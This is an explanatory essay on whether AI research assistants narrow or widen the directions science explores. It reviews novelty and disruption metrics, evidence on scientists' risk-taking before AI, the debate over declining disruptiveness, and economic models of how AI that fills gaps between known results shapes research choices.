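# Will AI research assistants narrow or widen the directions science explores?

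## What narrowing and widening mean, and how they are measured

An AI research assistant is any AI system that scientists use in research, from a program that predicts protein shapes to a chatbot that summarises papers. Scientists in most disciplines now use such systems, and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 sped up their spread considerably. Their effect on what scientists study is still disputed. Science narrows if the assistants draw research toward problems close to existing work, and widens if they make distant and risky problems easier to reach.

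An AI assistant can make research on both familiar and neglected topics easier, so whether it narrows or widens science isn't obvious. For example, a biochemist might choose between measuring one more variant of a well-known enzyme and starting on a family of enzymes that almost nobody has studied. A tool that predicts well for familiar enzymes might cut the first project from a year to a month. If its predictions also hold up on unfamiliar proteins, it might make the second project feasible, though still hard. Her choice will depend on which project the tool helps more, how long her grant runs and what her colleagues are likely to cite.

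Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, call the net effect on scientific creativity "theoretically ambiguous". AI may make local search (close to what a scientist already knows) more efficient while constraining distant search. For language models, Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, give one reason to expect narrowing and one to expect widening. A model that learned from existing text may favour canonical papers and familiar arguments. But it also makes synthesis faster and easier, which could bring together ideas that nobody would otherwise have had time to combine. The evidence so far is also mixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), an economics paper on AI and R&D, describes both signs of narrowing and research settings in which AI turned attention toward less-explored areas.

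### Predictive tools, chat assistants and agents

Some of the disagreement is about what "AI" refers to. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, sorts the systems by their role in research. Predictive tools, which he calls specialised scientific AI, do one narrow job. The standard example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure. Chat assistants search literature, write code and draft manuscripts, but only when a person asks. They run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. AI research agents also run on language models, but they break a goal into parts and carry out several research steps by themselves. Jedlička's examples include the AI Scientist from the company Sakana and Google's Co-Scientist. He puts robotic laboratories in a separate category but grants that they could count as a kind of agent.

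The line between a chat assistant and an agent is blurry. Jedlička lists ChatGPT Deep Research as an assistant but notes that it already behaves partly like an agent, so he treats the two as points on a continuum of autonomy.

The distinction still matters because these kinds of help enter research at different points. A scientist using a predictive tool has usually already chosen the problem, and the tool works best where there is plenty of training data. A chat assistant can affect what a scientist reads before choosing a problem, and an agent may choose the problem.

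Studies of AI in science mostly cover one kind of AI each, so their findings may not apply to other kinds. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, looked at natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025, so the AI in their sample is mainly predictive, though it also includes language models. Yan and Ni estimated how much of a paper's text a language model probably wrote, which is evidence about chat assistants as writing aids but provides little about other uses. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, had agents propose research ideas with no scientist choosing among them.

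### Individual novelty and collective breadth

Individual novelty is how far one paper departs from earlier work. Collective breadth is how widely a set of papers spreads over the possible topics. One can rise while the other falls. Suppose ten laboratories each study a different protein, and an AI model suggests the same unstudied protein to all ten. If they all switch to it, each laboratory writes a more novel paper than it otherwise would have, but the field goes from studying ten proteins to studying one. Conversely, a thousand groups can broaden a field without writing any novel papers if each makes a small, routine advance in a different direction.

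Some published evidence supports this kind of split. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites Doshi and Hauser (2024) as finding that AI help raised individual creativity but lowered the collective diversity of novel content. So a scientist may be right that an assistant gave her a fresh idea, but her report is still poor evidence about the diversity of ideas across the field.

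A loss of breadth is probably not always bad, since breadth is most valuable when nobody knows which direction is right. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) warns that AI may homogenise what scientists collectively produce, and argues that science has to tolerate many failed ideas to get the rare breakthrough. But it also points out that some problems, especially in mathematics, physics and chemistry, resemble a landscape with a single peak. If there is one correct answer and everyone can tell which direction leads toward it, sending people in many directions mostly wastes their time.

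Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, start from the principle that a paper is novel only relative to some body of prior work. In the tests they derive from this, a paper's novelty score should fall when the comparison set covers more of its content, rise when the set becomes less relevant to it, and fall when the set moves later in time. The same paper can therefore be novel compared with the last two years of its subfield but not compared with all of science, and two studies that use different comparison sets can produce different results without either being wrong.

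### New questions and new methods

A paper can also be new in its question or in its method. A researcher might use standard techniques to test whether a particular gut bacterium affects sleep, a question that nobody may have asked before. Another might apply a new type of neural network to a familiar question about a much-used tumour dataset. Overall novelty scores usually combine the two kinds of novelty, so if AI tools multiplied methods but left the questions unchanged, the result could look like widening.

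Tang and Yang assess the novelty of questions and methods separately. They prompted a language model to split each AI-generated idea into a research question and one or more methods, then checked whether each part already appeared in the five papers the agent had started from. The split is useful, but the bar is rather low, since a part that is absent from those five papers counts as new even if it appears elsewhere in the literature. Tang and Yang also note that engineers and natural scientists tend to innovate by finding new ways to tackle established problems, whereas in sociology and business new events keep supplying new questions.

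Ding and colleagues similarly distinguish recombinant novelty, which is an unusual combination of existing elements, from object novelty, which is the appearance of something that had no name before. They detect object novelty through new phrases. They also separate research that applies an existing AI model as a tool from research that adapts a model to a problem in its own field, because the two may lead to different kinds of novelty.

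### Citation networks and text embeddings

To say that one paper is "near" another, researchers need a map. The older kind is a citation network, which links each paper to the papers it cites. Direct citations are sparse, though, and two new papers on the same topic often don't cite each other. *Bibliographic coupling between scientific papers* (Kessler, 1963) avoided this problem by grouping papers according to the references they share. If one paper cites 30 works, another cites 25, and 6 appear on both lists, the two papers have a coupling strength of 6.

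Raw counts like this make unrelated papers look similar when the shared references are very widely cited. For example, a paper on crop yields and a paper on speech recognition may both cite the same optimisation algorithm. Tang and Yang therefore give less weight to references that many papers cite, then group papers with similar weighted reference lists into research areas.

The newer kind of map uses text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings a and b by the angle between them:

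cosine distance = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Two lists that point the same way have distance 0, and two at right angles have distance 1. If each text had only two numbers, the lists (1, 0) and (1, 1) would be 45 degrees apart, which gives a distance of about 0.29. Real embeddings are much longer, and SPECTER2, a model for scientific papers that several of these studies use, turns a title and abstract into 768 numbers.

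Agreement between a citation map and a text map built with SPECTER2 is not quite independent confirmation, because the text map also draws on citations. *SPECTER* (Cohan, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) trained the original model on the citation graph, as a signal of which documents are related, and SPECTER2 carries citation information too. The text map therefore reflects some of the researchers' citation habits.

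Once papers have positions, both novelty and breadth can be measured as distances. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) measures an individual paper's novelty by its distance to its 10 nearest neighbours from the previous two years. That distance tends to shrink over time simply because the space gets more crowded as papers accumulate. The study corrects for this by standardising scores within each year. The standardised scores can show whether some groups moved relative to others, but not whether the field as a whole became more or less novel.

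Tang and Yang average the distance between every pair of papers in a set, while Hao and colleagues use "knowledge extent", roughly the diameter of the region that a sample of papers covers. The two measures can give different results. If 99 papers are at one point and one paper is at distance 1 from them, the diameter is 1, the same as if half the papers were at each point, but the average pairwise distance is only 0.02. A larger sample is also more likely to contain an outlier, so a fair comparison needs samples of equal size.

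Embedding distance is good at detecting when whole documents resemble each other, but much worse at detecting when a paper's ideas have already appeared separately in earlier papers. Liu and Zhai tested several systems by altering the set of papers used for comparison. When they added an exact copy or a paraphrase of a paper, two embedding-based measures lowered its novelty score almost every time, as they should. When they instead reworded a quarter of the paper's claims and planted each one in a different earlier paper, the two measures lowered the score for only 66% and 53% of papers, and the second figure is barely better than chance.

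### Recombinant novelty and the z-score

The best-known measure of unusual combinations comes from *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013), a study of 17.9 million papers. The study treats a paper's reference list as the record of what its authors combined and tests whether those combinations are rarer than expected by chance.

The procedure starts with every pair of references in a paper's bibliography. Each pair of references becomes a pair of journals, and the researchers count how often that journal pair occurs across all papers published in the year. They also need to know how often it would occur by chance. For this they shuffle the citation links many times, while keeping the number of citations to and from every paper, and how those citations fall in time, the same as in reality. Large journals thus remain large in the shuffled networks,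 and only the pattern of who goes with whom is random. The z-score is then

z = (observed count − average count in the shuffled networks) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

Suppose a pair of journals appeared 30 times in the real data and 50 times on average after shuffling, with a standard deviation of 5. Its z-score would be −4, and the negative score would make the pair atypical, whereas a positive score would make it conventional. In the data for 1980, *Tetrahedron* paired with *Experientia* scored 21.55, while *Tetrahedron* paired with *Life Sciences* scored −17.67.

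A paper with many references has many such scores, which Uzzi and colleagues summarize with two numbers. The median measures how conventional the bulk of the paper is, and the 10th percentile reflects its most unusual combinations. A paper has "tail novelty" if its 10th percentile is below zero. Most papers are very conventional. In the 1990s, half had a median above 99.5 and only 41% had tail novelty.

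Both numbers helped predict citations. Among papers that were more conventional than most at the median and also had tail novelty, 9.11% became hits, meaning the top 5% by citations. The rate was 5.82% for papers with only the conventional core, 5.33% for those with only the unusual tail, and 2.05% for those with neither. A paper that is unusual throughout is therefore not obviously ideal. If an AI assistant gave scientists a firmer conventional base and one unusual element, their papers would count as novel by this measure and might well be cited more.

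The weak point of the Uzzi indicators is that they represent each reference by the journal it appeared in. Two articles in the same chemistry journal can be about different things, and a strange idea published in a mainstream journal is counted as mainstream. Later measures use concepts instead. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the subject headings that indexers attach to medical papers. It applied them to 142,036 articles in *PLoS ONE* and got closer agreement with expert judgements than the Uzzi indicators did.

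Even so, a score built from pairs ignores how all of a paper's ideas relate to one another. *Beyond Pairwise Distance* (2026) models a paper's concepts as a network, and its measure distinguishes novel papers better than the usual averages over pairs. But measures that look for new words and new combinations of words did better on Nobel Prize-winning publications, apparently because the network measure relies on a fixed list of subject headings, which has no entry for a new concept. That is a serious gap when the aim is to detect science moving into new areas.

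### The disruption index

Recombinant novelty is based on the work a paper drew on, while the disruption index is based on how later researchers used the paper. Funk and Owen-Smith devised the index for patents in 2017, and *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) applied it to papers. The idea is that later authors will cite a paper without the work it built on if it opened a new direction, and will cite both if it refined an existing one.

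To compute the index, take one paper and sort the later papers into those that cite only it (F), those that cite both it and at least one of its references (B), and those that cite its references but not the paper itself (R). Then

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

Suppose there are 15 later papers, of which 7 cite only the focal paper, 3 cite it together with its references, and 5 cite only its references. The full index is (7 − 3) / 15 ≈ 0.27. Yan and Ni use a simplified version that leaves out the last group, which gives (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.40. The scale runs from −1, for a paper that purely develops earlier work, to 1, for one that purely displaces it.

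Wu and colleagues illustrate the range of scores with two famous physics papers that had received similar numbers of citations. One introduced a model of self-organised criticality and scores 0.86, because later authors mostly cite it without citing its references. The other reported creating a Bose–Einstein condensate, a state of matter that Bose's and Einstein's work had anticipated. It scores −0.58, because authors who cite it nearly always cite Bose and Einstein too. Its chief author won a Nobel Prize for the work, so a low score does not mean that a result is minor.

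The choice of formula affects the score. If one of the references in the worked example were a famous methods paper, the number of later papers citing only the references might be 5,000 instead of 5. The simplified index would stay at 0.40, but the full index would drop to about 0.0008, even though citations to the focal paper hadn't changed. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023) reviews another defect, which appears if the original figures are swapped so that 3 later papers cite only the focal paper and 7 cite it with its references. The simplified index is then −0.40 and the full index is −0.27. The 5 papers that cite only the references make the focal paper look less consolidating, when they should count against it.

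Missing data also distort disruption scores. If a database doesn't index books, a paper that cites only books gets the maximum score of 1 from its first citation onward. Leibel and Bornmann report that 27.5% of papers in a Chinese social-science index scored exactly 1, compared with under 2% in most of the other fields compared. Databases also cover older work less completely, which is one reason to be cautious about the finding that papers have become less disruptive since the Second World War.

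Timing may be the biggest problem in measuring AI's effect on disruption. *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin et al., 2025) found that a five-year citation window can reverse the apparent relationship between team size and disruption, because the transformative work of small teams often takes a decade or more to show. Chat assistants have been in wide use only since late 2022, so Yan and Ni had to work with windows of 12 to 24 months, while the advice in Leibel and Bornmann's review is to use at least three years. Early disruption scores for AI-assisted papers are useful, but they will remain provisional until citations have had more time to accumulate, however many papers are studied.

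The disruption index sometimes picks out the work that experts consider groundbreaking. In Wu and colleagues' data, the average score of Nobel-winning papers falls in the most disruptive 2%. Of the later comparisons that Leibel and Bornmann collect, one had a similar result, one found no difference between prize-winning papers and others from the same journals, and one found that prize-winning papers were, if anything, more consolidating. Disruption also differs from novelty, so a rise in disruption is not evidence that scientists are asking new questions. One study in the review links high scores to new methods and low scores to new theories, while another links high scores to theoretical originality and finds no link for methods.

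### What published papers leave out

None of these measures captures quality. Asking experts to rate novelty directly does not easily fix this, as Liu and Zhai show. They took papers from a leading machine-learning conference that required reviewers to score novelty, and kept the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring papers on which reviewers agreed. A paper's group matched the accept-or-reject decision in 93.5% of cases for one type of novelty score and 97% for the other, so the scores were in practice close to a judgment of the whole paper.

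Using an AI model as the judge introduces a different error. *AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an idea seems original to such a judge whenever the idea's precedents are missing from the model's memory. Its scoring method first retrieves earlier papers, then requires the model to base its assessment on them.

These measures also don't capture whether a result is true. A fabricated result with an unusual mix of references gets the same z-score as a sound one with the same references. A false claim would look disruptive if many papers refuted it, citing it but no earlier work.

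Publication data also miss the attempts that never become papers. Leibel and Bornmann note that databases omit many publications and that reference lists omit many of the influences on a paper. Failed projects are even harder to see, which could hide either narrowing or widening. A chemist might use a predictive tool to try 50 bizarre molecules on a computer, abandon 49 of them within a week, and publish on the one that resembles known compounds. Her search would have become far wider, but the literature would show an ordinary paper. It would show the same paper if an assistant had successfully advised her against the bizarre molecules before she tried any.

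Questions that nobody asked are the hardest to account for, because every measure above compares papers with other papers. The shuffled networks in the z-score only rearrange existing citations, and a diameter or an average distance describes only the spread of work that people did. If AI leads a field to miss a question it would otherwise have asked, there is no paper to measure. The most that researchers can do is find comparable scientists who worked without the AI and see what they studied.

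## How scientists chose between safe and risky work before AI

Most scientists already worked close to existing knowledge before they had AI assistants, so finding the same pattern now is, by itself, weak evidence about AI's effect. The most detailed measurements of their earlier choices come from biomedical chemistry, where topics are easy to record because a paper's topic is roughly the set of molecules it deals with.

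### Repeats, new links and jumps

In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013; published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015), Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans mapped the chemicals in biomedical papers as a network. They used about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database whose indexers list the chemicals in each paper, and linked two chemicals if they appeared in the same paper. By 2008 the network had 181,078 chemicals and almost 85 million links. An algorithm then split it into clusters of chemicals that tend to appear together, which roughly match subfields.

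With this map, Foster and colleagues could sort every link in a paper into one of five strategies:

- repeat consolidation: studying a known pair of chemicals from the same cluster
- repeat bridge: studying a known pair from different clusters
- new consolidation: linking two known chemicals from the same cluster for the first time
- new bridge: linking two known chemicals from different clusters for the first time
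- jump: studying a chemical that was not yet in the network

For example, a 2007 paper showed that a short peptide protects neurons against kainic acid, a neurotoxin. Both substances belonged to the same neurobiology cluster, but nobody had linked them before, so the link was a new consolidation.

Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of links were repeats, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% were jumps. These shares barely changed over those 25 years, even though the number of untried pairs of chemicals grew from 22 times the number of known pairs to 188 times.

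To separate what scientists preferred from what was available, Foster and colleagues fitted a simple model in which the chance of choosing a type of research depends on the number of opportunities multiplied by a bias. The odds of a repeat over a new link are then

P(repeat) / P(new) = (ρ / ν) × (R / N)

where R counts the known links (once for each time they have appeared), N counts the untried pairs, and ρ and ν are the biases toward repeats and new links. N grew much faster than R while the odds stayed about the same, so the bias toward repeats must have risen. New bridges were more common than new consolidations, which looks adventurous, but most untried pairs lie in different clusters. Relative to what was available, scientists increasingly favoured new links inside a cluster, though this trend may have levelled off.

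The stable shares are solid evidence, but the rising bias is harder to interpret. Ten times as many chemicals form about a hundred times as many pairs, and many of those pairs may be pointless to study. Foster and colleagues accept that most pairs could be worthless and still think scientists missed opportunities. But if the fraction of pairs worth studying fell as the network grew, some of the apparent bias was good judgement.

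### What risky work earned

Risky papers received more citations on average. The table gives Foster and colleagues' figures for papers published from 1983 to 2002, with citations counted over the three years after publication. Here a "new link" paper has at least one new link but no new chemical, and a "jump" paper has at least one new chemical.

| Type of research | Share of links | Mean citations per paper | Break-even chance of success, relative to a repeat |
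|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 85.8% | 8.38 | 1 |
| New link | 12.4% | 11.00 | 0.76 |
| Jump | 1.8% | 12.90 | 0.65 |

The last column shows how likely a project must be to succeed, relative to a repeat, to earn the same expected citations. For a new link, this is 8.38 / 11.00 ≈ 0.76. If 90% of repeat projects lead to a paper, about 69% of new-link projects and 58% of jumps would have to do so. Foster and colleagues think the real success rates are probably lower, in which case repeats maximise expected citations. They couldn't check this because failed projects leave no papers. Citations to rarer strategies also varied more, so even a risky project that was published could easily go unnoticed.

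Foster and colleagues argue that scientists take risks for the chance of exceptional recognition. They examined papers by winners of 137 prizes in biomedicine and chemistry and found more jumps and more new consolidations than usual. This suggests that prizewinners often did something new inside an established subfield. Ball's *Scientists are playing it too safe when choosing topics for investigation* describes a related analysis in which prizewinners were more likely to connect previously disconnected parts of the network. It is therefore unclear how far from familiar topics a scientist has to go to win a prize.

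Two studies of science more broadly also found that unusual work can be highly cited. In the data of Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, highly cited papers were most common among those that added a few unusual combinations to a conventional core, so a scientist who wanted citations had reason to be only a little unusual. *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) counted papers as novel if they cited pairs of journals nobody had cited together before. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited in the long run, but not in the first few years, which may be too late to help a scientist on a three-year contract. They also tended to appear in journals with lower impact factors.

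### What caution cost the field

Safe choices can help a scientist's career but still slow down the field. Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) tried to measure this slowdown with a similar network in *Choosing experiments to accelerate collective discovery*. They drew on more than 2 million papers and almost 300,000 patents, according to Nautilus' *Why Is Biomedical Research So Conservative?*.

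In the model used by Rzhetsky and colleagues, a molecule is important if it has many links, and a problem is difficult if the two molecules involved are far apart in the network. A research strategy is a set of preferences about importance and distance. The researchers first inferred the strategy that best matched the published record. They then used a supercomputer to simulate thousands of alternatives on a sample of the network, and compared how many experiments each needed to uncover a given share of the links.

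Scientists' actual strategy of concentrating on important molecules and their neighbours worked well at first. A molecule with a hundred undiscovered partners is a good place to look, because many experiments will find one. Once scientists have found ninety of them, most further experiments on that molecule either repeat a known result or find nothing. The most efficient strategies therefore became riskier as scientists discovered more of the network. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) notes that the real fields grew more conservative instead. In the simulations, publishing failed experiments also sped up discovery, because other groups no longer had to repeat them.

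These results depend on defining a discovery as a new link. As Ball points out, a scientist can usefully explain how a known drug works without adding one. The simulated communities were also searching for links that real scientists had since published, so we can learn little from the model about areas where nobody ever looked. I trust the direction of the result more than any particular estimate of lost efficiency.

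Two researchers outside the project raised broader doubts in Inside Science's *Is Science Getting Less Risky?* (2015). Daniele Fanelli noted that observational data can't show whether the caution came from bad incentives or rational scientific choice. John Ioannidis argued that step-by-step progress is sometimes worth more than disruptive innovation, although he agreed that funding panels rarely approve truly innovative proposals. Work on human genes partly answers Fanelli. *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored* found that scientists neglect even highly promising genes that they could study with existing technology. Its possible reasons include grant support, the availability of reagents and the career prospects of junior researchers. At least some of the neglect is therefore hard to explain by scientific merit.

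### The dispute over declining disruption

A larger and more contested body of evidence concerns how later scientists used each paper. *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), which Park, Leahey and Funk published in *Nature* in 2023, applied the disruption index to almost 45 million papers from 1945 onward and 3.9 million patents from 1980 onward. Average disruption fell over time for both.

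Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attribute the measured decline in disruptiveness to faulty records. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it, as does a paper that cites only unindexed books. Suppose papers with recorded references always average 0.02, and the share of papers with missing references falls from 20% to 5%. The overall average would then drop from about 0.22 to 0.07, even though science hadn't changed.

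Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers with a score of exactly 1. A plotting bug had left these papers out of the original charts, but the analysis included them. Removing them almost eliminated the decline among papers, and removing the equivalent patents reduced the decline among patents. Holst and colleagues also opened 100 papers that a second database, SciSciNet, listed as having no references, and found that 93 did have them.

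Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, accept that the charts were wrong but reject the claim that the decline is an artefact. They removed every paper without references from the critics' preferred dataset, and average disruption still fell by 15.53 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. For comparison, team size rose by 27.96 points on the same kind of scale. They also found that 20% of the records they could match in the critics' sample were not research. These included obituaries, *For Dummies* guides and Dr. Seuss books, which cite nothing. Of the 100 papers that the critics had opened, 48 were also in Web of Science, the database used for the original result on papers, and Web of Science had the references for 45 of those 48.

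That last check weakens the case that missing references explain the original result. Removing every paper with a score of 1 is also too severe a test, because it discards any genuinely disruptive papers along with the bad records. But the size of the decline is still debatable. In Park and colleagues' regression, which adjusts for papers without references, the index falls by 0.082. That is small on a scale from −1 to 1, but scores are so tightly bunched that a change of that size would move a median paper to the 93rd percentile.

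Longer reference lists can also lower the index. In the earlier example, 7 later papers cited only the original paper, 3 cited it with its references, and 5 cited only its references, which gave an index of 0.27. If 3 of the first 7 had longer bibliographies that included one of the older works, the index would be (4 − 6) / 15 ≈ −0.13. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) make this kind of objection in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*. Park and colleagues reply that their original regressions controlled for changing citation practices, and they point to Yu and colleagues' analysis of 114 million papers, which addressed citation inflation and still found a decline.

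Park and colleagues replied in *Nature* in August 2026 to a critique whose title said only that artefacts "can partially drive" the measured decline. That seems about right. Some decline probably remains after the corrections, but what it means is less clear. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) suggests that the index may mostly capture how far papers generalise earlier work, rather than their capacity to found new lines of research. A lower average on the index also does not show that scientists studied fewer topics.

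### Ageing scientists

An older scientific workforce may be one cause of the decline. *Aging and the Narrowing of Scientific Innovation* (Cui, Lin and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) analysed more than 12.5 million scientists who published between 1960 and 2020. As scientists' academic age increased, their papers connected more previously unconnected ideas but were less likely to displace established ones. Whether older scientists look more or less innovative therefore depends on the measure, and the "narrowing" in the title refers mainly to the drop in displacing established ideas.

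*Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance* (Cui, Wu and Evans, 2022), an earlier version of the research, shows that the average age of the works a scientist cites rises from about eight years to twelve over a forty-year career. The works scientists cite most tend to date from just before their own first paper. Older scientists also return to familiar topics more often and are more likely to criticise the work of younger colleagues.

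Fields with a larger share of scientists at least twenty years into their careers took up new topics more slowly. Ageing predicted later slowdowns better than slowdowns predicted later ageing, which fits the idea that ageing causes them, but the 2022 version says it cannot identify causal mechanisms. Scientists who worked with younger colleagues, changed institutions or explored new topics cited newer work than their peers did. Doing these things may refresh scientists' ideas, or scientists with fresh ideas may be more willing to do them.

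Reputation may matter as much as age. In the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age*, Evans, one of the authors, compares well-known scholars to ageing musicians whose fans want to hear the old hits. In the 2022 data, scientists who had their biggest success early shifted toward older references faster, which fits this comparison.

### What an AI assistant would inherit

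If a biochemist asks a language model trained on this literature for a promising partner for some protein, it may well suggest a popular molecule just because the training text mentions popular molecules so often. It may also overstate the certainty of popular claims. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* found that claims about drugs and genes replicated less often when they came from overlapping groups with shared methods. Agreement among many papers can therefore be weaker evidence than it looks.

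The record also leaves out most failures. An assistant that finds no paper on a pair of molecules can't tell whether nobody tried the experiment or ten laboratories tried it and gave up. Rzhetsky and colleagues' simulations suggest that publishing failures would help. But *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows that access to data on past attempts can hinder breakthroughs.

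A system trained on a conservative record can still suggest unconventional work. *Predicting Scientific Discoveries* describes a model that used data on which researchers study which materials, as well as the text of papers. Its predictions of which materials scientists would find to be thermoelectric (able to turn heat into electricity) were correct 76% of the time, against 48% for a model that used text alone. Used directly, such a system identifies discoveries that scientists were likely to make soon anyway, but developers can also use it to look for promising materials that no existing group is well placed to notice. In 2015 Evans told Inside Science that his team hoped to use gaps in the research record in a similar way, to choose experiments that the community was unlikely to try.

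Scientists' past habits also complicate comparisons between those who use AI and those who don't. The University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* reports that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63%, but this figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether the adopters preferred popular problems before they used AI.

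Even an unbiased assistant would serve scientists who need publications. Suppose a repeat project has a 90% chance of success and a new-link project has a 50% chance. Based on Foster and colleagues' citation averages, a scientist could expect about 7.5 citations from the repeat and 5.5 from the new link. If an assistant raised the new link's chance of success to 70%, its expected citations would rise to 7.7, just enough to make it the better choice. But if the assistant also halved the time a repeat takes, the scientist could finish two repeats in the same period and expect about 15 citations, nearly twice as many as from the new link.

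## Economic models of what cheaper search does to research choices

Economists have modeled when an AI assistant would push researchers toward repeating earlier work and when it would push them toward making new connections. The models give different answers, mainly because their assumptions about what AI does differ.

### Why researchers take short steps

Several of these models build on *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2025), which does not itself include AI. It treats the questions in a field as points on a line, with similar questions close together. For example, each point might be a dose of a drug, and the question is what effect that dose has. The true answers follow a random path along the line (a Brownian motion), so neighbouring doses tend to have similar effects and distant ones can differ a lot. Scientists know the answers at a few points and estimate the rest.

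The uncertainty of an estimate depends only on where the dose lies relative to the known ones. Beyond the known range, the variance equals the distance to the nearest known dose. Between two known doses a distance X apart, the variance at distance d from one of them is

σ² = d(X − d) / X

Between two known results X units apart, the variance is highest in the middle, where it equals X/4. If every 10 mg counts as one unit and scientists know a drug's effects at 10 mg and 50 mg, the gap is 4 units wide, so the variance at 30 mg is 4/4 = 1. At 80 mg, 3 units past the last known dose, the variance is 3.

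A new answer is valuable because it improves decisions about nearby doses. A doctor who relies on an estimate gets a payoff of 1 − σ²/q, where q is the largest variance she will tolerate, and she gets 0 if she does nothing. Suppose q = 1, and measure value in units of the gain from going from doing nothing to making perfect decisions across a 10 mg range of doses. If the known doses are 10 mg and 50 mg, testing 30 mg is worth 1.33. If they are 10 mg and 30 mg, the variance in the middle is 0.5, and testing 20 mg is worth only 0.33. Doubling the width of the gap doubles the variance in the middle and quadruples the value of testing there, at least up to a width of 40 mg.

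The scientist could also go past 50 mg. For a step of length d, up to 4q, the value is

V = d − d² / 6q

A longer step puts more doses between two known points but makes the estimate for each dose less precise. The best step is 3q, which is worth 1.5 in the example. Filling a gap is worth more than this only if the gap is wider than about 4.3q. The value starts to fall once the gap is too wide for one answer to make most of it usable.

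The model so far has assumed that research costs nothing. Carnehl and Schneider add a cost by assuming that a researcher looks for the answer in an interval around her best estimate. The more uncertain the answer, the wider the interval she has to search for the same chance of success, and the cost rises in proportion to the variance. Testing 80 mg therefore costs three times as much as testing 30 mg. With this cost, researchers who expand the known range take steps of between 2q and 3q, which is shorter than is best for society, and they also fail too often. Each step leaves a gap too narrow to be worth filling, so the field keeps moving outward in short steps.

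Carnehl and Schneider relate this result to the caution that Foster and colleagues measured in biomedical chemistry. The comparison is loose because most of the links in Foster and colleagues' data repeated earlier ones, whereas researchers in the model gain nothing from studying a question that already has an answer.

A "moonshot" in this model is a discovery more than 3q beyond the known range. If a scientist jumps 6 units, to 110 mg, the immediate value is only 1.15, because doses in the middle of the new gap are still too uncertain to use. But the next researcher can now estimate the result at 80 mg from known results on both sides, with a variance of 1.5 instead of 3, and is more likely to succeed. Carnehl and Schneider find that moonshots are worthwhile if society is patient and research costs are neither very low nor very high.

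If research were free, two ordinary steps of 3 would reach the same place as a moonshot and deliver more of the value early. Gans therefore argues in *A Simplified Quest for Knowledge* that moonshots are never socially optimal in a direct comparison, and that the case for them rests on second-best reasons. Carnehl and Schneider also find no use for moonshots when research is free, so the dispute is mostly about emphasis. Moonshots compensate for the short steps and frequent failures that research costs cause.

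In this model, an AI assistant that made every kind of search cheaper would widen research only modestly, because steps lengthen toward a limit of 3q as costs fall toward zero. In an earlier version of the paper, Carnehl and Schneider show that a funder who wants moonshots has to reward successful discoveries, even if she could eliminate the researcher's costs. Cheap AI labour also works by cutting costs, so it would not be enough to produce moonshots either.

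### AI that fills gaps between known answers

Most AI tools help more with some research questions than with others. Gans (2025), in *A Quest for AI Knowledge*, models an AI that can interpolate between known results but not extrapolate beyond them. Given a drug's effects at 10 mg and 50 mg, it can predict the effect at 30 mg but not at 100 mg.

In the paper's current abstract, Gans's result depends on whether scientists or decision-makers use the AI. When scientists use it, it lowers the cost of working inside established areas, which encourages them to fill gaps there. This case is the closest to an AI research assistant, and the predicted effect is narrower exploration.

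The better-known threshold result concerns decision-makers, such as a doctor who asks an AI model about doses that nobody has tested. In the June 2025 version, Gans assumes that the AI gives perfect answers between any two known points that are close enough together, and no help if they are further apart. Scientists earn rewards in proportion to how much their discoveries improve decisions, so they have reason to put discoveries where the AI can use them. A step within the AI's range is worth its full length, because every decision in the new gap becomes perfect. A longer step is worth d − d²/6q, as before. If q = 1 and research is free, the best choices are:

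| Widest gap the AI can fill | Scientist's best step | Value of the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

An AI with a range of 1 is too weak to affect the scientist's choice. With a range of 2, she shortens her step, because perfect answers across a short gap are worth more than rough answers across a longer one. Gans calls this "working to the AI". With a range of 4, she takes a longer step than she would without AI. In this example, narrowing starts at a range of 1.5 and turns into widening at 3.

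The shorter steps can still produce more value. After ten successful discoveries with an AI of range 2, the field has advanced 20 units instead of 30, but the discoveries are together worth 20 instead of 15. Gans therefore treats the reduced novelty as an efficiency gain.

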